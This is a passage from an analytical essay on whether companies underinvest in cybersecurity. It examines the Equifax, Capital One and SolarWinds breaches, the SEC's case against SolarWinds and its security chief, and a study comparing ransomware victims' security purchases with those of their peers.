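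The true figure was probably somewhere in the middle. The first row would be right only if Equifax gave security no higher priority after one of the worst breaches in American history, and the last only if the move to the cloud cost nothing extra. The settlement minimum is a useful guide because it sets a yearly amount, but not all of it had to be spent on security, and it covers a later and longer period than the other rows.

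Learning from the breach could explain a budget 2.4 times as large. In the earlier example of a firm unsure of its own risk, one breach tripled the estimated chance of another. If Equifax's estimate also tripled, and it discovered that a breach would cost twice as much as it had thought, its expected loss would be six times as large. The doubling in cost is plausible, since a company that had looked at Target's breach might have expected to lose about $300 million, and Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million in the federal settlement alone.

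However, Equifax's history makes it less plausible that the breach tripled its estimate of the risk. Senator Brown reminded Smith that an earlier breach at TALX, a payroll business Equifax had bought, exposed data on workers at the supermarket chain Kroger. Equifax should already have learned something from that breach. If each dollar of security achieves more at first (β = 2), the expected loss would have to rise about 14 times to justify the same budget. Learning can hardly explain a budget six times as large, because that would mean Equifax had underestimated its expected loss by a factor of 36. If it was that wrong about the danger to its main asset, it could have found out for less than the breach cost.

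One-off costs also make the jump a poor measure of the earlier yearly shortfall, because Equifax may have been doing several years of postponed work at once. Suppose it had put off $30 million of security work a year for ten years and then did it all in three. Its security spending would rise by $100 million a year, more than three times the earlier yearly shortfall.

### Which failures money would have fixed

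Equifax didn't publish prices for the individual repairs, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Failure in 2017 | Remedy | Would it have needed a much bigger budget? |
|---|---|---|
| The warning went to an outdated mailing list | A current list, with a named person responsible for each system | No |
| The scan missed the portal | A full inventory of systems and a check that repairs were in place | Probably not, though it would have taken staff time |
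| The monitoring certificate expired | A record of expiry dates and someone to act on it | No |
| Thieves found unencrypted passwords | Encryption and tighter control of passwords | Probably not |
| The databases had no limit on queries | Limits, with alerts for unusual activity | Probably not |
| The portal gave access to 48 unrelated databases | Separating the databases from one another | Quite possibly, because the systems were old and complex |

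The cheap measures would have done most to prevent the breach. If Equifax had installed the patch, the thieves couldn't have got in through the portal in May as they did. With a working certificate, it would probably have noticed them much sooner. Separating the databases, the expensive measure, would mainly have limited how much they could steal. More money might therefore have made the breach smaller, but better management of the existing budget could have prevented it.

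Still, 225 people may have been too few. Correcting one mailing list or renewing one certificate costs almost nothing, but a company with thousands of systems has to do such things constantly, and overworked teams miss more of them. Equifax now counts more than 4,000 business applications and handles over 213,000 findings a year about flaws in just one type of software package. Smith called the missed repair a "human error", which sounds like one person's lapse, but hundreds of expired certificates point to a process that didn't work.

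But even if a proper process had cost much more than a mailing list, it would have been a good investment. Suppose an inventory, better scans and a team to check repairs had cost $5 million a year, or 6% of the old security budget. Avoiding the $700 million settlement alone would have justified that spending if it cut the yearly chance of such a breach by 0.7 percentage points. Equifax didn't need a breach to learn that the process was worth fixing, because it already had its auditors' findings on its repairs and knew of a rule that it wasn't enforcing. This is private underinvestment in a particular task, and Equifax could perhaps have paid for it by moving money within its security budget.

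Shareholders had an interest in that too. Equifax's share price fell from about $146 to $93 after the announcement, a loss of $6.4 billion by Senator Tim Scott's calculation. Even if much of that loss was temporary, it was far more than the cost of keeping track of software. Most of the people in the files had never chosen to deal with Equifax, and they can't easily replace a stolen Social Security number. So even a budget that was right for shareholders would probably have been too small for them.

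Equifax's later results are encouraging but hard to judge. The company reports that an outside research firm scored its security programme at 4.4 in 2025, using a framework from the US standards agency NIST, and that it has beaten all major industry benchmarks for six years running. It also reports taking an average of one minute to detect a threat, compared with the 76 days that the thieves went unnoticed in 2017. But that average includes a huge number of routine threats, so it is a poor guide to how quickly Equifax would notice a skilled intruder using stolen passwords. Equifax also chose which results to publish, and it had held certifications before the breach, which it then lost.

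Equifax was still improving some of its basic security work after most of the $3 billion programme was finished. An expired certificate and an incomplete inventory of systems both contributed to the breach. In 2025 Equifax launched a tool that automatically renews certificates for its applications, and one of its priorities for 2026 is to check that its inventory is complete. It may have renewed certificates reliably by other means since 2017, though, and every large company has to keep updating its inventory.

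## Capital One: a breach at a company that already spent heavily

Equifax struggled to keep track of old systems, whereas Capital One had some of the most modern technology of any large bank. Hackett (2019) describes in *After the Capital One Breach, Should Big Business Fear the Public Cloud?* how the bank was moving its computing to Amazon's cloud and planned to go from eight data centres in 2014 to none by the end of 2020. The bank also said it had "invested heavily in cybersecurity" for years, but it gave no figure, so we have only its word and its reputation for this. Still, it is hard to argue that Capital One underfunded its computer systems, and it lost data on more than 100 million people anyway.

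### The fault

The intruder got in through a poorly configured firewall, according to McMillan (2019). A firewall filters traffic between a company's systems and the internet. This one also had permission to read far more stored data than it needed. Capital One could have prevented both errors without buying a new product if its staff had set up the existing one correctly and checked their work.

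The intrusion took place on 22 and 23 March 2019. Capital One learned of the fault nearly four months later, on 17 July, when an outside researcher reported it through the bank's channel for tips. The bank said it fixed the fault immediately, made sure it had no others like it, and extended its automatic scans to look for the problem continuously. The repair seems to have been quick and cheap once the bank knew about the fault.

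Some of the bank's earlier spending did work, though encryption didn't help because the intruder's access also unlocked the data. Capital One had replaced most US social security numbers with substitute values and protected the originals separately, so the intruder got only about 140,000 of these numbers from records on 100 million Americans. In Canada, the intruder got about a million social insurance numbers from records on 6 million people, probably because the bank had applied this protection much less thoroughly there.

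### What the accounts show

In July 2019 Capital One expected the incident to cost $100 million to $150 million that year, mainly for customer notices, credit monitoring, technology and lawyers. Its insurance covered up to $400 million after the first $10 million. Like Target, the bank reported the costs as one-off items and left them out of its adjusted results.

The breach cost Capital One $72 million in 2019, of which insurance covered $34 million, according to its annual report. The next year's report gives a further $27 million after insurance. The expense table in the company's *Form 10-K* for 2021 no longer lists the incident.

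Capital One said in July 2019 that any extra security investment would come from its current budget. In its annual report for that year, it said that it expected to invest more but would stay within its existing target for operating costs as a share of revenue. Its expense tables for 2019 to 2021 have no separate line for security, and the lines where most of the money would appear show no clear jump.

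| $ million | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | 5,727 | 6,388 | 6,805 | 7,421 |
| Professional services | 1,145 | 1,237 | 1,312 | 1,440 |
| Communications and data processing | 1,260 | 1,290 | 1,215 | 1,262 |
| All non-interest expenses | 14,902 | 15,483 | 15,056 | 16,570 |
| Incident costs after insurance (included above) | – | 38 | 27 | not listed |

Capital One's spending on pay rose fastest in 2019, but much of that growth began before the bank knew of the breach. It added about 3,100 employees in the first half of the year and 1,200 in the second.

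These figures could still hide a large rise in security spending. If the bank had spent $300 million a year on security and then doubled that, the extra $300 million would be only 2% of its expenses. It would also be less than the $417 million rise in pay in 2020, which Capital One attributes to investment in technology.

The cost target doesn't rule out a large rise either, because the bank seems to have missed it. It had planned to cut operating costs to 42% of revenue by 2021, but its accounts for that year imply about 45% before any adjustments. The difference is roughly $900 million. The pandemic and rising pay for technology staff could explain all of it, but extra security spending may have contributed.

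If Capital One paid for the improvements out of its current budget, it behaved much like the defender in Barth and colleagues' model, who moves a fixed budget towards the places attackers have used. That would mean the bank had money to spare or had been spending some on less useful things. However, it promised to do so on the day it announced the breach, when it had good reason to reassure investors about its profits.

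### The regulator's order

On 6 August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million, about five days of the bank's 2019 profit. The fine was the OCC's first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020).

The OCC (2020) said that the bank failed to set up an effective risk assessment process before it moved important systems to the cloud, and was then slow to correct the problems. It gave the bank some credit for notifying customers and for its remediation work.

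The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), which Capital One accepted without admitting or denying the findings, dates the bank's risk-assessment failure to around 2015. It also criticises the bank's network security, its controls against data leaks and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors missed many weaknesses in the cloud systems and didn't report effectively on the ones they found. When they did raise concerns, the board sometimes failed to hold managers to account.

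None of these findings says that the security budget was too small. The order doesn't set a minimum for spending either, unlike Equifax's settlement with consumers. Instead, it told the bank to:

- appoint a committee, with a majority of outside directors, to oversee the corrections and meet at least quarterly
- draw up plans within 90 days for better risk assessment, cloud security, testing and internal audit
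- list its security controls in the cloud, test them, and either fix each gap or formally accept the risk
- make managers explain to the board why important problems remained unsolved
- send the OCC a risk assessment before any major technology change.

The last requirement may have cost Capital One more than the fine did, since its strategy depended on changing its technology quickly. The other requirements would also have taken a lot of staff time, and the order required the board to ensure the bank had enough staff. But Capital One had already adopted four action plans, and the OCC let it use them to meet the requirements. The order therefore can't explain why the bank began making changes, although the bank may have expected the order because the OCC had examined it in 2019.

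The Federal Reserve Board (2020) issued a similar order to the bank's parent company. The OCC has since lifted its own order against the bank (American Banker, *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*).

Before its breach, Equifax had no federal regulator that routinely inspected its data security. Capital One had the OCC, which examines national banks periodically. Those examinations didn't prevent the breach, and it isn't clear from the order when examiners first noticed the weaknesses. Pressure from a regulator before a breach may do little if the company has never seen that regulator impose a large fine for the same failure.

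### Departing staff and unfinished work

After the breach, the Wall Street Journal published an account of the bank's security unit based on unnamed sources. About a third of the unit's employees had left in 2018, and the staff shortage had come up at board level, according to Benzinga's summary, *Capital One Cyberbreach A Result Of High Turnover*. Employees had told internal auditors and senior executives about the problems, and many in the unit believed that understaffing had led the bank to neglect routine measures, according to Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues*. More than a year earlier, the bank had also bought software to help detect breaches, but it still hadn't installed it, according to Gizmodo's summary.

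The unhappy employees' account fits the OCC's later findings about alerts, audits and follow-up, though they may have exaggerated. It isn't clear that anyone had warned the bank about this particular firewall.

These accounts also show that a budget can be a poor measure of protection. The uninstalled software would count as security spending, although it protected nothing. Staff turnover has a similar effect. If a third of a team leaves in a year and each replacement takes six months to find, the team is about 17% short on average, but its approved budget stays the same. Comparing that budget with other banks' budgets would not reveal the shortage.

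In November 2019 Capital One moved its CISO, Michael Johnson, to an advisory role and began looking for a replacement outside the company. At least 12 security employees had left since the breach, according to PYMNTS's *CapOne Security Head Transferred In Wake Of Data Breach*.

### What the breach cost the bank

In February 2022 a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement with customers, according to Capital One. The bank paid $190 million (Fortune), or about $1.90 for each American affected, compared with $1.46 for Anthem. Together with the fine and the incident costs after insurance, this comes to about $335 million, or 6% of the bank's 2019 profit, though insurers may have paid part of the settlement. Capital One (2025) says it doesn't believe the incident materially affected its strategy or results.

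The bank was lucky, though. The FBI arrested the intruder within days of the discovery, and prosecutors believed they had recovered the data and saw no evidence that anyone had used it for fraud. A criminal gang might have sold the same records, which would have cost customers, and probably the bank, much more. The $335 million is therefore likely to be less than the bank should have expected to lose from a breach of this size.

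### Too little money or money in the wrong place

A company with several systems should apply Gordon and Loeb's rule about the last dollar to each of them. If the last dollar spent on every system saves more than a dollar of expected loss, the security budget is too small. If it saves a lot on one system and very little on another, the company can become safer by moving money from the second to the first.

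Suppose a bank spends $100 million a year protecting its old data centres and $20 million protecting its cloud systems. Spending another $1 million on the cloud would reduce expected losses by $5 million, while cutting $1 million from the data centres would raise them by only $500,000. The bank should move the money, but its total of $120 million may be about right or even too high. If thieves break into the cloud before the bank moves the money, investigators will find that it spent too little there and may well conclude that it spent too little on security overall.

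A misdirected budget can also lead to a jump in spending. After a breach, it is often easier to get new money for the cloud team than to take it from the data centre team. The bank might add $20 million even though moving existing money would have achieved most of the same improvement in security. The increase would then be larger than the shortfall in the old total.

The evidence that Capital One misdirected its security spending and followed up poorly is stronger than the evidence that it spent too little. The bank had configured its firewall badly and hadn't installed detection software it owned, and it said it could pay for improvements without a larger budget. Reports of understaffing are the main evidence that it spent too little, but they are ambiguous because people leave over bad management as well as low pay.

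Whether the bank should have found the fault itself depends on how many similar faults it would have had to look for. A $1 million-a-year scan for this fault would have been worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $335 million loss by 0.3 percentage points. But nobody knew beforehand which fault an intruder would use. If the bank had needed 100 such scans, at $100 million a year, together they would have had to cut that chance by 30 points. The first calculation seems closer to the bank's situation, because a firewall that faces the internet and can read customer data would probably have been near the top of any sensible list of things to check.

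### Weak control of a new technology

Poor control of a new technology can be a form of underinvestment, but the missing money may not belong in the security budget. Suppose a bank saves $200 million a year by closing its data centres and moving to the cloud, where its systems need $30 million a year of new controls. With those controls, the move still saves $170 million a year. A manager who skips them can report the full $200 million, and the security budget looks no smaller than before. The bank has underinvested in the move by leaving out part of its cost.

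Delaying a move to assess its risks can cost more than the assessment itself. In the same example, a three-month risk assessment might cost $1 million in staff time but $50 million in delayed savings. If a breach would cost the bank $335 million, the assessment would have to cut the total chance of one by about 15 percentage points to justify its cost. A bank could reasonably decide to move first and assess the risks along the way. That wouldn't excuse weaknesses that remained years later, when checking for them no longer delayed anything.

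Capital One could also argue that it was still learning, because it moved to the cloud earlier than most large banks and had few breaches at similar companies to learn from. Some weak points may have been hard to predict. But the bank undercut this argument in July 2019, when it said that this type of fault was "not specific to the cloud" and that the same components existed in ordinary data centres. If so, the danger was already familiar. A company also has to notice attacks to learn from them, and Capital One found out about this one from a stranger.

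## SolarWinds: rebuilding software production and the case against its security chief

The SolarWinds attackers used the company's software mainly to get into other organisations, whereas the thieves at Target, Equifax and Capital One wanted data that those companies held. Most of the harm fell on SolarWinds' customers, including US government agencies, so the case is the clearest of the four tests of social underinvestment.

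### An attack through an update

Much of the public detail comes from a lawsuit by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that protects investors. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), the earliest confirmed intrusion was in January 2019. Using stolen login details and a device that SolarWinds didn't manage, the attackers entered its virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees work remotely. They then moved from the office network to the one where engineers built software. They used accounts with administrator rights, switched off antivirus software and copied about 7 million emails.

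Engineers write a program as source code, and a build system turns that code into the finished product. In November 2019 the attackers inserted harmless test code into builds of Orion, the company's network management program. Nobody noticed, so in February 2020 they began adding malicious code. Customers had little reason to distrust the resulting update, because it was genuinely from their supplier.

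Two customers reported suspicious behaviour in Orion before the attack was discovered. In June 2020 a federal agency told SolarWinds that the software was trying to contact unknown websites, and in October a cybersecurity firm reported something similar. SolarWinds investigated but didn't find the cause. The SEC alleged that when the firm asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything like this before, an employee said no and then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied". In December another cybersecurity firm took the Orion code apart and found the malicious part within days. A better investigation in June might have exposed the attack six months earlier and spared customers a lot of harm.

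### Who bore the loss

The incident cost SolarWinds $3.5 million in 2020 and $33.1 million in 2021 after insurance, according to results it published in February 2022. Nobody has a comparable figure for its customers. If each of the 18,000 customers that may have installed the updates had spent $10,000 checking its systems, the total would have been $180 million, about five times SolarWinds' own cost. This estimate excludes any extra costs to the roughly 100 organisations whose networks the attackers explored, and the harm from what a foreign intelligence service learned from government email.

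Software makers often try to limit what they owe customers when a product fails. SolarWinds warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that many of its suppliers do this.

Shareholders also suffered, though. The share price fell about 35% by the end of December 2020, which would be a loss of roughly $2.3 billion at that August's price of about $21. Some of the fall reflected fear of lost sales and lawsuits, and that fear was partly exaggerated. Revenue in 2021 was $719 million, almost the same as the year before. A year after the attack, the chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told Fortune that renewal rates were "almost back to our historical levels" (Vanian (2021), in *SolarWinds tries to rebuild its reputation a year after its huge hack*).

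The case for more security spending depends heavily on which of these losses we count. If another incident would cost SolarWinds $37 million, an extra $20 million a year on security would have to cut the yearly chance of one by 55 percentage points to be justified, which is implausible. If the company counts a $2.3 billion loss to shareholders, a cut of less than one point is enough. So a manager who considered only the bills the company was likely to face would have spent too little for shareholders as well as for society.

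Unlike the people in Equifax's files, SolarWinds's customers had chosen the company and could leave. In principle they could also have paid more for a safer product, which would have given the company a reason to consider their losses. But they couldn't see how SolarWinds built its software, so they had to rely on what it told them, mainly in a "Security Statement" on its website. In a September 2020 blog post, Timothy Brown, who ran security at SolarWinds, advised buyers to examine their software suppliers because "Their security is your security".

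### Building the software three times

SolarWinds called its response "Secure by Design". The main change was to the build system, where the attackers had hidden their code.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three isolated environments at the same time, and signs and verifies each step, according to CIO Influence. An ordinary build system produces only one version of a program, so there is no other version to compare it with to detect tampering. If the same source code always gives the same result, a difference between SolarWinds' three versions is a sign of tampering. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three without anyone noticing.

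Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of secretly altering any one build. If the three builds are independent, the chance of altering all three is 0.1%. If one stolen administrator password gives access to all three, the chance is still 10%. Separate access is therefore as important as the extra builds. Vanian reports that each build requires its own security checks and authorisations.

Other changes make it harder for an attacker to stay hidden. The new system creates build environments for a single task and then destroys them (MSSP Alert). SolarWinds also recompiles everything from the original source code, so that nothing can enter any other way. In a sponsored article for VentureBeat, SolarWinds quoted Brown as saying that the attackers had avoided the system that stores source code because "they knew that they would get caught there". Comparing the three builds wouldn't catch malicious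 code in the source itself, since all three would include it.

The company also added more testing. It set up a team to attack its own systems and audit builds while they were running (SolarWinds). It ran two programmes that paid outsiders for finding flaws, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, and regularly sent employees fake scam emails.

SolarWinds created a cybersecurity committee of Ramakrishna and two board members, and gave its security chief more authority and resources, so that top managers would hear about security risks. By 2024 the board had a technology and cybersecurity committee. The other three companies hired security chiefs from outside or went looking for one, but SolarWinds promoted Brown from vice president to CISO in January 2021. The directors may have thought he had given good advice but lacked the power to act on it, or they may simply have wanted continuity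 in a crisis.

SolarWinds developed the new build system on an accelerated schedule over about a year and announced it in June 2022 (Computer Weekly). It released parts of the system for anyone to use because, according to its announcement, its old build process was "common throughout the technology industry". The company had an interest in saying so. But if it was right, SolarWinds was no worse than its peers at this step, and the rebuild looks more like learning from the breach than catching up with other firms. The whole industry could also have been ignoring a risk to its customers.

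### What the rebuild cost

In February 2021 SolarWinds said it would spend $20 million to $25 million that year on security initiatives. That sum also had to cover higher insurance costs and professional fees, according to CRN's *SolarWinds To Spend Up To $25M On Security Following Attack*. Ramakrishna described the spending as "extensions and investments for us going forward" more than as repairs.

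| | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Planned extra spending in 2021 | $20m–$25m | 2.0%–2.5% of 2020 revenue, or 2.8%–3.5% of 2021 revenue |
| Incident costs after insurance, 2020 | $3.5m | 0.5% |
| Incident costs after insurance, 2021 | $33.1m | 4.6% |

The planned spending is shown as two percentages of revenue because SolarWinds spun off its business serving firms that manage other companies' networks in July 2021. SolarWinds made the plan before the spin-off, when its revenue including that business was $1.02 billion. Its later accounts exclude the business, and the percentages for incident costs are based on those accounts. SolarWinds says its security investments are in addition to the incident costs.

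Ramakrishna later told Vanian that changes to software development and related IT had raised the company's expenses by 10% to 15%. Excluding incident costs, share-based pay and similar items, the company's costs were about $380 million in 2020, so the increase would be $38 million to $57 million, about twice the announced plan. If he meant only research and development costs, the increase would be $7 million to $11 million.

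The accounts don't settle this. On the same basis, research and development costs rose by 21% in 2021 and administrative costs by 18%, a combined $26 million. That increase could cover the announced plan only if almost nothing else in those departments grew. Total costs rose by 13%, which matches Ramakrishna's estimate, but a quarter of the increase was in sales and marketing.

SolarWinds also didn't say what it had spent on security before, so the size of the jump in percentage terms is unknown. An extra $20 million would triple a budget of $10 million but raise one of $40 million by half. Outsiders can't see whether the spending lasted, because the company's public reporting ended when the private equity firm Turn/River took it private in 2025.

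Fear of regulators probably isn't the main explanation for the new spending, since SolarWinds announced it more than two and a half years before the SEC sued. Pressure from customers is more plausible. Customers were asking about the attack when their contracts came up for renewal, and Ramakrishna told investors that some were taking "a wait-and-see attitude". A new build system would help sales by giving SolarWinds something to show these customers, and it would also address the weakness the attackers had used.

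### The SEC's complaint

On 30 October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Brown, for fraud. It alleged that their public statements about the company's security contradicted what employees said internally. The SEC had never before charged a CISO personally over alleged cybersecurity violations, according to *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024). The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that the company and Brown had ignored "repeated red flags" for years (Fortune, 2023).

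The complaint quotes many internal messages. In June 2018 a network engineer pointed out that devices the company didn't manage could connect to the VPN. Two months later the engineer warned that an intruder could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". A manager passed the warning to Brown that August and again in January 2020, noting that the proposal "did not get any traction". According to the SEC, SolarWinds could have closed the gap with software it already had, at "little or no cost". The attackers used the gap about six months after the first warning.

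In October 2018, the month SolarWinds went public, Brown wrote that the company's security left critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". In 2019 the chief information officer told the chief executive that the company had too few people to respond to security incidents, and called this a "key risk". That November an outside researcher found that the password for a server that distributed updates, "solarwinds123", was exposed on a public website. In October 2020 an engineer wrote that the company couldn't fix its list of known flaws within five years, "even if we hire like crazy".

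### How the case ended

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims on 18 July 2024. The broadest relied on a law requiring public companies to have "internal accounting controls", including controls that let people use company assets only with management's permission. The SEC argued that SolarWinds's network and source code were assets, so poor security broke this law. Engelmayer held that the law covers financial accounting. He wrote that under the SEC's reading, it could also regulate the padlocks on storage sheds and safety measures at water parks.

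Engelmayer also rejected the claims about the company's warnings to investors, because he found that the warnings had set out the risks "in stark and dire terms". The SEC objected that SolarWinds hid how much it knew in its first notice of the attack, but Engelmayer thought the notice had "bluntly reported brutally bad news". He dismissed the claims about blog posts and podcasts because the statements in them were too vague for investors to rely on. He wrote that the company hadn't known that the incidents two customers reported in 2020 were part of one large attack, and that the SEC was judging with hindsight.

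Engelmayer let the fraud claims about the Security Statement go ahead. In the statement, SolarWinds said it enforced complex passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that the company gave administrator rights to employees almost indiscriminately and that Brown knew it. At this stage, Engelmayer was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to fraud.

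The claims weakened in 2025, when the SEC accepted in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had put the practices in its Security Statement into effect, including limits on access based on people's jobs and rules for complex passwords (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, *SolarWinds Dismissed*). SolarWinds called this "a remarkable change of tune" when it asked for judgment without a trial (MLex, *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack*, 2025). The SEC would also have had trouble showing that the Security Statement deceived investors. SolarWinds had written it for customers and published it nearly a year before it had any public shareholders (law firm Morrison Foerster, *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*).

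The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claims again. It said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission’s position on any other case" (SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025)). The SEC's priorities had changed under a new administration, so the dismissal isn't a finding that the company's security was good, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was false.

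### What the warnings prove about the budget

The VPN warning is the best evidence of neglect because it described a particular gap before the attack, and by the SEC's account the gap could have been fixed for almost no money. If that is right, SolarWinds failed its shareholders as well as its customers, much as Equifax did with its missed patch. But failing to make such a cheap repair is weak evidence that the budget was too small. The repair also might not have stopped a foreign intelligence service, which could have looked for another way in. The SEC accepts that the attackers may have entered earlier by other means.

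The messages about staffing bear more directly on the budget, and the public record on Target and Equifax contains nothing as explicit. But they are weaker evidence because most date from June to November 2020, after the attackers had put their code into Orion. More engineers that summer might have helped find the code but couldn't have kept it out. The chief information officer's warning in 2019 is more useful because it came before the malicious code and went to the person who could have asked the board for money.

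Even so, as with Equifax's backlog, a long list of unfixed flaws doesn't show that every repair was worth paying for. We also don't know what SolarWinds would have had to give up to hire more engineers.

The complaint cites a September 2019 assessment in which an employee compared the company's practices with a list of 325 security controls for US government systems and marked only 21, or 6%, as in place. That figure may be too low, because another 106 controls "may be in place" but needed a closer look. The true share could have been anywhere from 6% to 39%. Even 39% is poor for a company that sold software to government agencies, but the list was demanding and doesn't show what the missing controls would have cost.

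The SEC's lawyers also selected the quotations by searching years of messages for the worst ones, and security staff routinely discuss weaknesses as part of their job. Serrin Turner, a lawyer for SolarWinds and Brown, says the SEC "mischaracterized internal documents" to invent failures (Todd (2025), in *Litigators of the (Past) Week*). Turner's account is as one-sided as the complaint, but the SEC's later concessions support at least part of it.

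Brown had less sympathy for breached companies before SolarWinds became one. In a September 2019 interview he said of them, "It was 100 percent their choice", and blamed most successful attacks on silly mistakes such as badly stored passwords and unpatched systems. The documents support a narrower claim about SolarWinds, that managers knew of a serious gap and left it open. It is much less certain that they also chose too small a budget.

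### Whether liability makes companies safer

The argument for holding companies and security chiefs liable is that it gives them a reason to act on warnings. A likely penalty, like the threatened fine in the earlier credit bureau example, can make a repair worth the company's money even if customers get most of the benefit. Personal liability could have a stronger effect, because a CISO who might end up in court has good reason to insist that the finance chief answer a request. SolarWinds paid Brown's legal costs, but he still spent two years accused of fraud.

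The opposing argument is that people will stop writing warnings down. The SEC built much of its case from employees' frank messages, and Engelmayer noted the irony that the SEC accused Brown of hiding risks from senior managers while relying on evidence that he had repeatedly raised them. Critics of the case said it could discourage companies from examining their own weaknesses (Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from SEC v. SolarWinds Motion to Dismiss Hearing*). Turner told Todd that he had already helped companies set up ways for lawyers to supervise what security staff write, though he also warned against overdoing it.

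Liability could make a company fix a larger share of reported weaknesses, but it could also discourage engineers from reporting them, and either effect could be larger. Suppose engineers report ten serious weaknesses a year and the company fixes five. If liability raises the share fixed to 80% but reports fall to six, the company fixes slightly fewer than five. If reports fall only to eight, it fixes more than six. The SolarWinds case offers little evidence on which outcome is more likely, since those who predicted less reporting were mostly security chiefs, software companies and their lawyers, all of whom had something to lose from liability.

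The part of the case that survived until 2025 wouldn't necessarily have led to repairs. It concerned a false statement, and SolarWinds could have removed the sentences about passwords and access without improving either. Because Engelmayer let the specific claims proceed and threw out the vague ones, lawyers may well advise companies to be vague. Customers would then find it even harder to tell a careful supplier from a careless one, unless they refused to buy without details. The SEC's newer disclosure rules for public companies limit this somewhat.

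The SEC was also acting for investors, so even a complete victory would not have made SolarWinds pay for the losses of the agencies and companies that used Orion. A rule that charged software makers for part of their customers' losses, whether or not anybody had written a warning, would address this more directly and give engineers no reason to keep quiet. But a company with $700 million in yearly revenue couldn't cover the losses of 18,000 customers after a large attack by a foreign government, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt either way has less reason to pay for the last few precautions.

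## What studies of many breached firms find

The breaches at Target, Equifax, Capital One and SolarWinds were unusually large, so these companies may be a poor guide to what most firms do. Nobody can observe what they would have spent without a breach, either. Studies that compare many breached firms with similar firms that had no known breach can partly solve both problems.

### Ransomware victims and their peers

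In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) followed 102 US organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. They paired each victim with an organisation that had not reported an attack, was in the same narrow line of business and had about as many employees. They used a commercial database to see which of 507 security products each organisation had in 2018 and in 2022.

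Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected firms over the same period. Suppose the affected firms go from two products to six while the unaffected firms go from two to five. The affected firms added four products, but they would probably have added three anyway, so the attack explains only one. This assumes that without the attacks both groups would have changed by the same amount. Hajizada and colleagues can't check whether the two groups had changed by similar amounts before the attacks, because they have data from only one earlier date.

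The researchers counted how many of five security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) an organisation covered with at least one product. They also counted four core product types: firewalls, systems that control who can log in to what, protection for individual computers, and tools that collect and analyse security alerts.

| Average per organisation | Victims, 2018 | Peers, 2018 | Victims, 2022 | Peers, 2022 | Extra gain for victims |
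|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 | 1.51 | 2.42 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core product types (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Product categories (of 12) | 1.87 | 2.01 | 4.31 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| All security products | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.51 | 5.11 | 1.51 (not statistically significant) |

The last column gives the study's own estimates, which differ slightly from what the averages imply.

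Before the attacks, the victims and their peers did not differ measurably. Afterwards, the victims had gained 0.88 functions and their peers 0.42, so nearly half of the victims' growth would probably have happened anyway. For all products together, the share is almost two-thirds. A company that compares its security before and after a breach, as most announcements do, would attribute all of this growth to its response.

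Some of the growth may not be real, because the 2022 database covered more products and classified them differently. Those changes should affect victims and peers equally, so they shouldn't account for the victims' extra gain. That gain is clearest in the core product types, which the peers, on average, didn't add.

The result for all products is too uncertain to rule out an effect. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to an extra gain of more than three products. Hajizada and colleagues put more weight on the other measures because a second firewall adds to the total without covering anything new.

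### What the equal start implies

The study counts against the idea that breached firms had typically bought much less security than their peers. If victims had usually been the most careless firms in their industries, they should have had less protection in 2018, but the data make a large gap in functions unlikely. The victims could still have had up to 30% fewer products in total.

Both groups may still have bought too little. They covered only about 1.5 of the five functions, and only 2% of sites in the whole 2022 database covered all five. Hajizada and colleagues call this "quite troubling", although the database may miss some products. A small firm might also be right to leave a function uncovered if the product would cost more than it saved.

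A product count would also miss most of the failures in the four cases. Target owned two products that detected the thieves, and Equifax owned a traffic-inspection device with an expired certificate. Both companies could have owned as many products as their peers, or more, while neglecting the work needed to make them useful.

The breached firms started out no worse than their peers, which fits rational learning well. They suffered an attack, changed their view of the danger and bought more security. But the peers were in the same industries and could have learned from the same attacks. The breached firms' larger gain means that the peers learned less. That is reasonable if being attacked teaches a firm something about its own systems that outsiders can't see, but less so if the peers weren't paying attention.

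Marti (2024) finds some evidence of inattention in health care. When a product turns out to have security flaws, health-care providers hardly change what they buy. They follow their purchasing groups or the local market leader, even though a hospital's choice of product affects its risk of a breach. A small hospital with no security experts may have good reason to copy a larger one, but if the larger one isn't looking at security either, the whole group can overlook flaws that would have been easy to learn about.

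Outside pressure could also explain the results. An organisation that wants to satisfy an auditor or a nervous customer can buy one product for each unmet item on a checklist, and its coverage would rise as it did in the study. But ransomware locks up the victim's own systems, so the victim bears much of the loss and needs less outside pressure to respond than a company that has lost other people's data.

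Hajizada and colleagues also report that victims moved towards large vendors and vendors that sell several kinds of security product. This result is less reliable because it relies on a formula that treats going from no such products to one as a hundredfold increase. On average, victims had 7.31 products from vendors that sell several kinds in 2022 and their peers had 7.25, although the victims had started slightly lower. These averages are also higher than the average total number of security products, so the two counts must measure different things.

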